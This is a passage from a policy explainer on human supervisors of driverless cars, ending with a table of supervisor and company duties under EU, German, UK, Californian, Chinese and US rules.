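The best rule depends on what the supervisor does. When the supervisor drives a car remotely, fixed limits on speed and delay make sense, because the danger depends on how far the car travels during the delay, which can be calculated. When the supervisor only advises the car, the company should have to show in a simulated emergency that its cars get correct answers quickly enough, whether by adding staff or reducing requests. A minimum ratio of supervisors to cars is a reasonable stopgap where a regulator can't yet run such a test. The same approach would suit software agents,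 since a limit of ten agents per person doesn't account for the difference in risk between sorting email and moving money.

### Who must do what

| Regime | The supervisor | The company | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Needs competence, training, authority and support | Provider designs for oversight; deployer assigns it, monitors, reports and keeps logs | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
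| Germany, driverless vehicles | Approves manoeuvres, deactivates the driving system, contacts passengers | Keeper maintains, inspects and insures the vehicle | In force since 2021 |
| Germany, remote driving | Steers from a control room | Obtains approval and meets technical requirements | Five-year trial since December 2025 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Works for a licensed operator | Operator handles problems; authorised company answers for the driving and discloses safety information | Passed; full system planned for late 2027 |
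| California | Must be reachable by emergency officials | Maintains an emergency line and directs cars away from closed areas | Emergency duties in force since July 2026 |
| China | At least one per three driverless taxis, under trial guidelines | Obtains permits; builds cars that can reach a safe stop alone | Permits resumed; new standard applies from July 2027 |
| US federal rules | No specific standard | Reports crashes, but not how often staff intervene | Senator Markey has called for an investigation and promised a bill |
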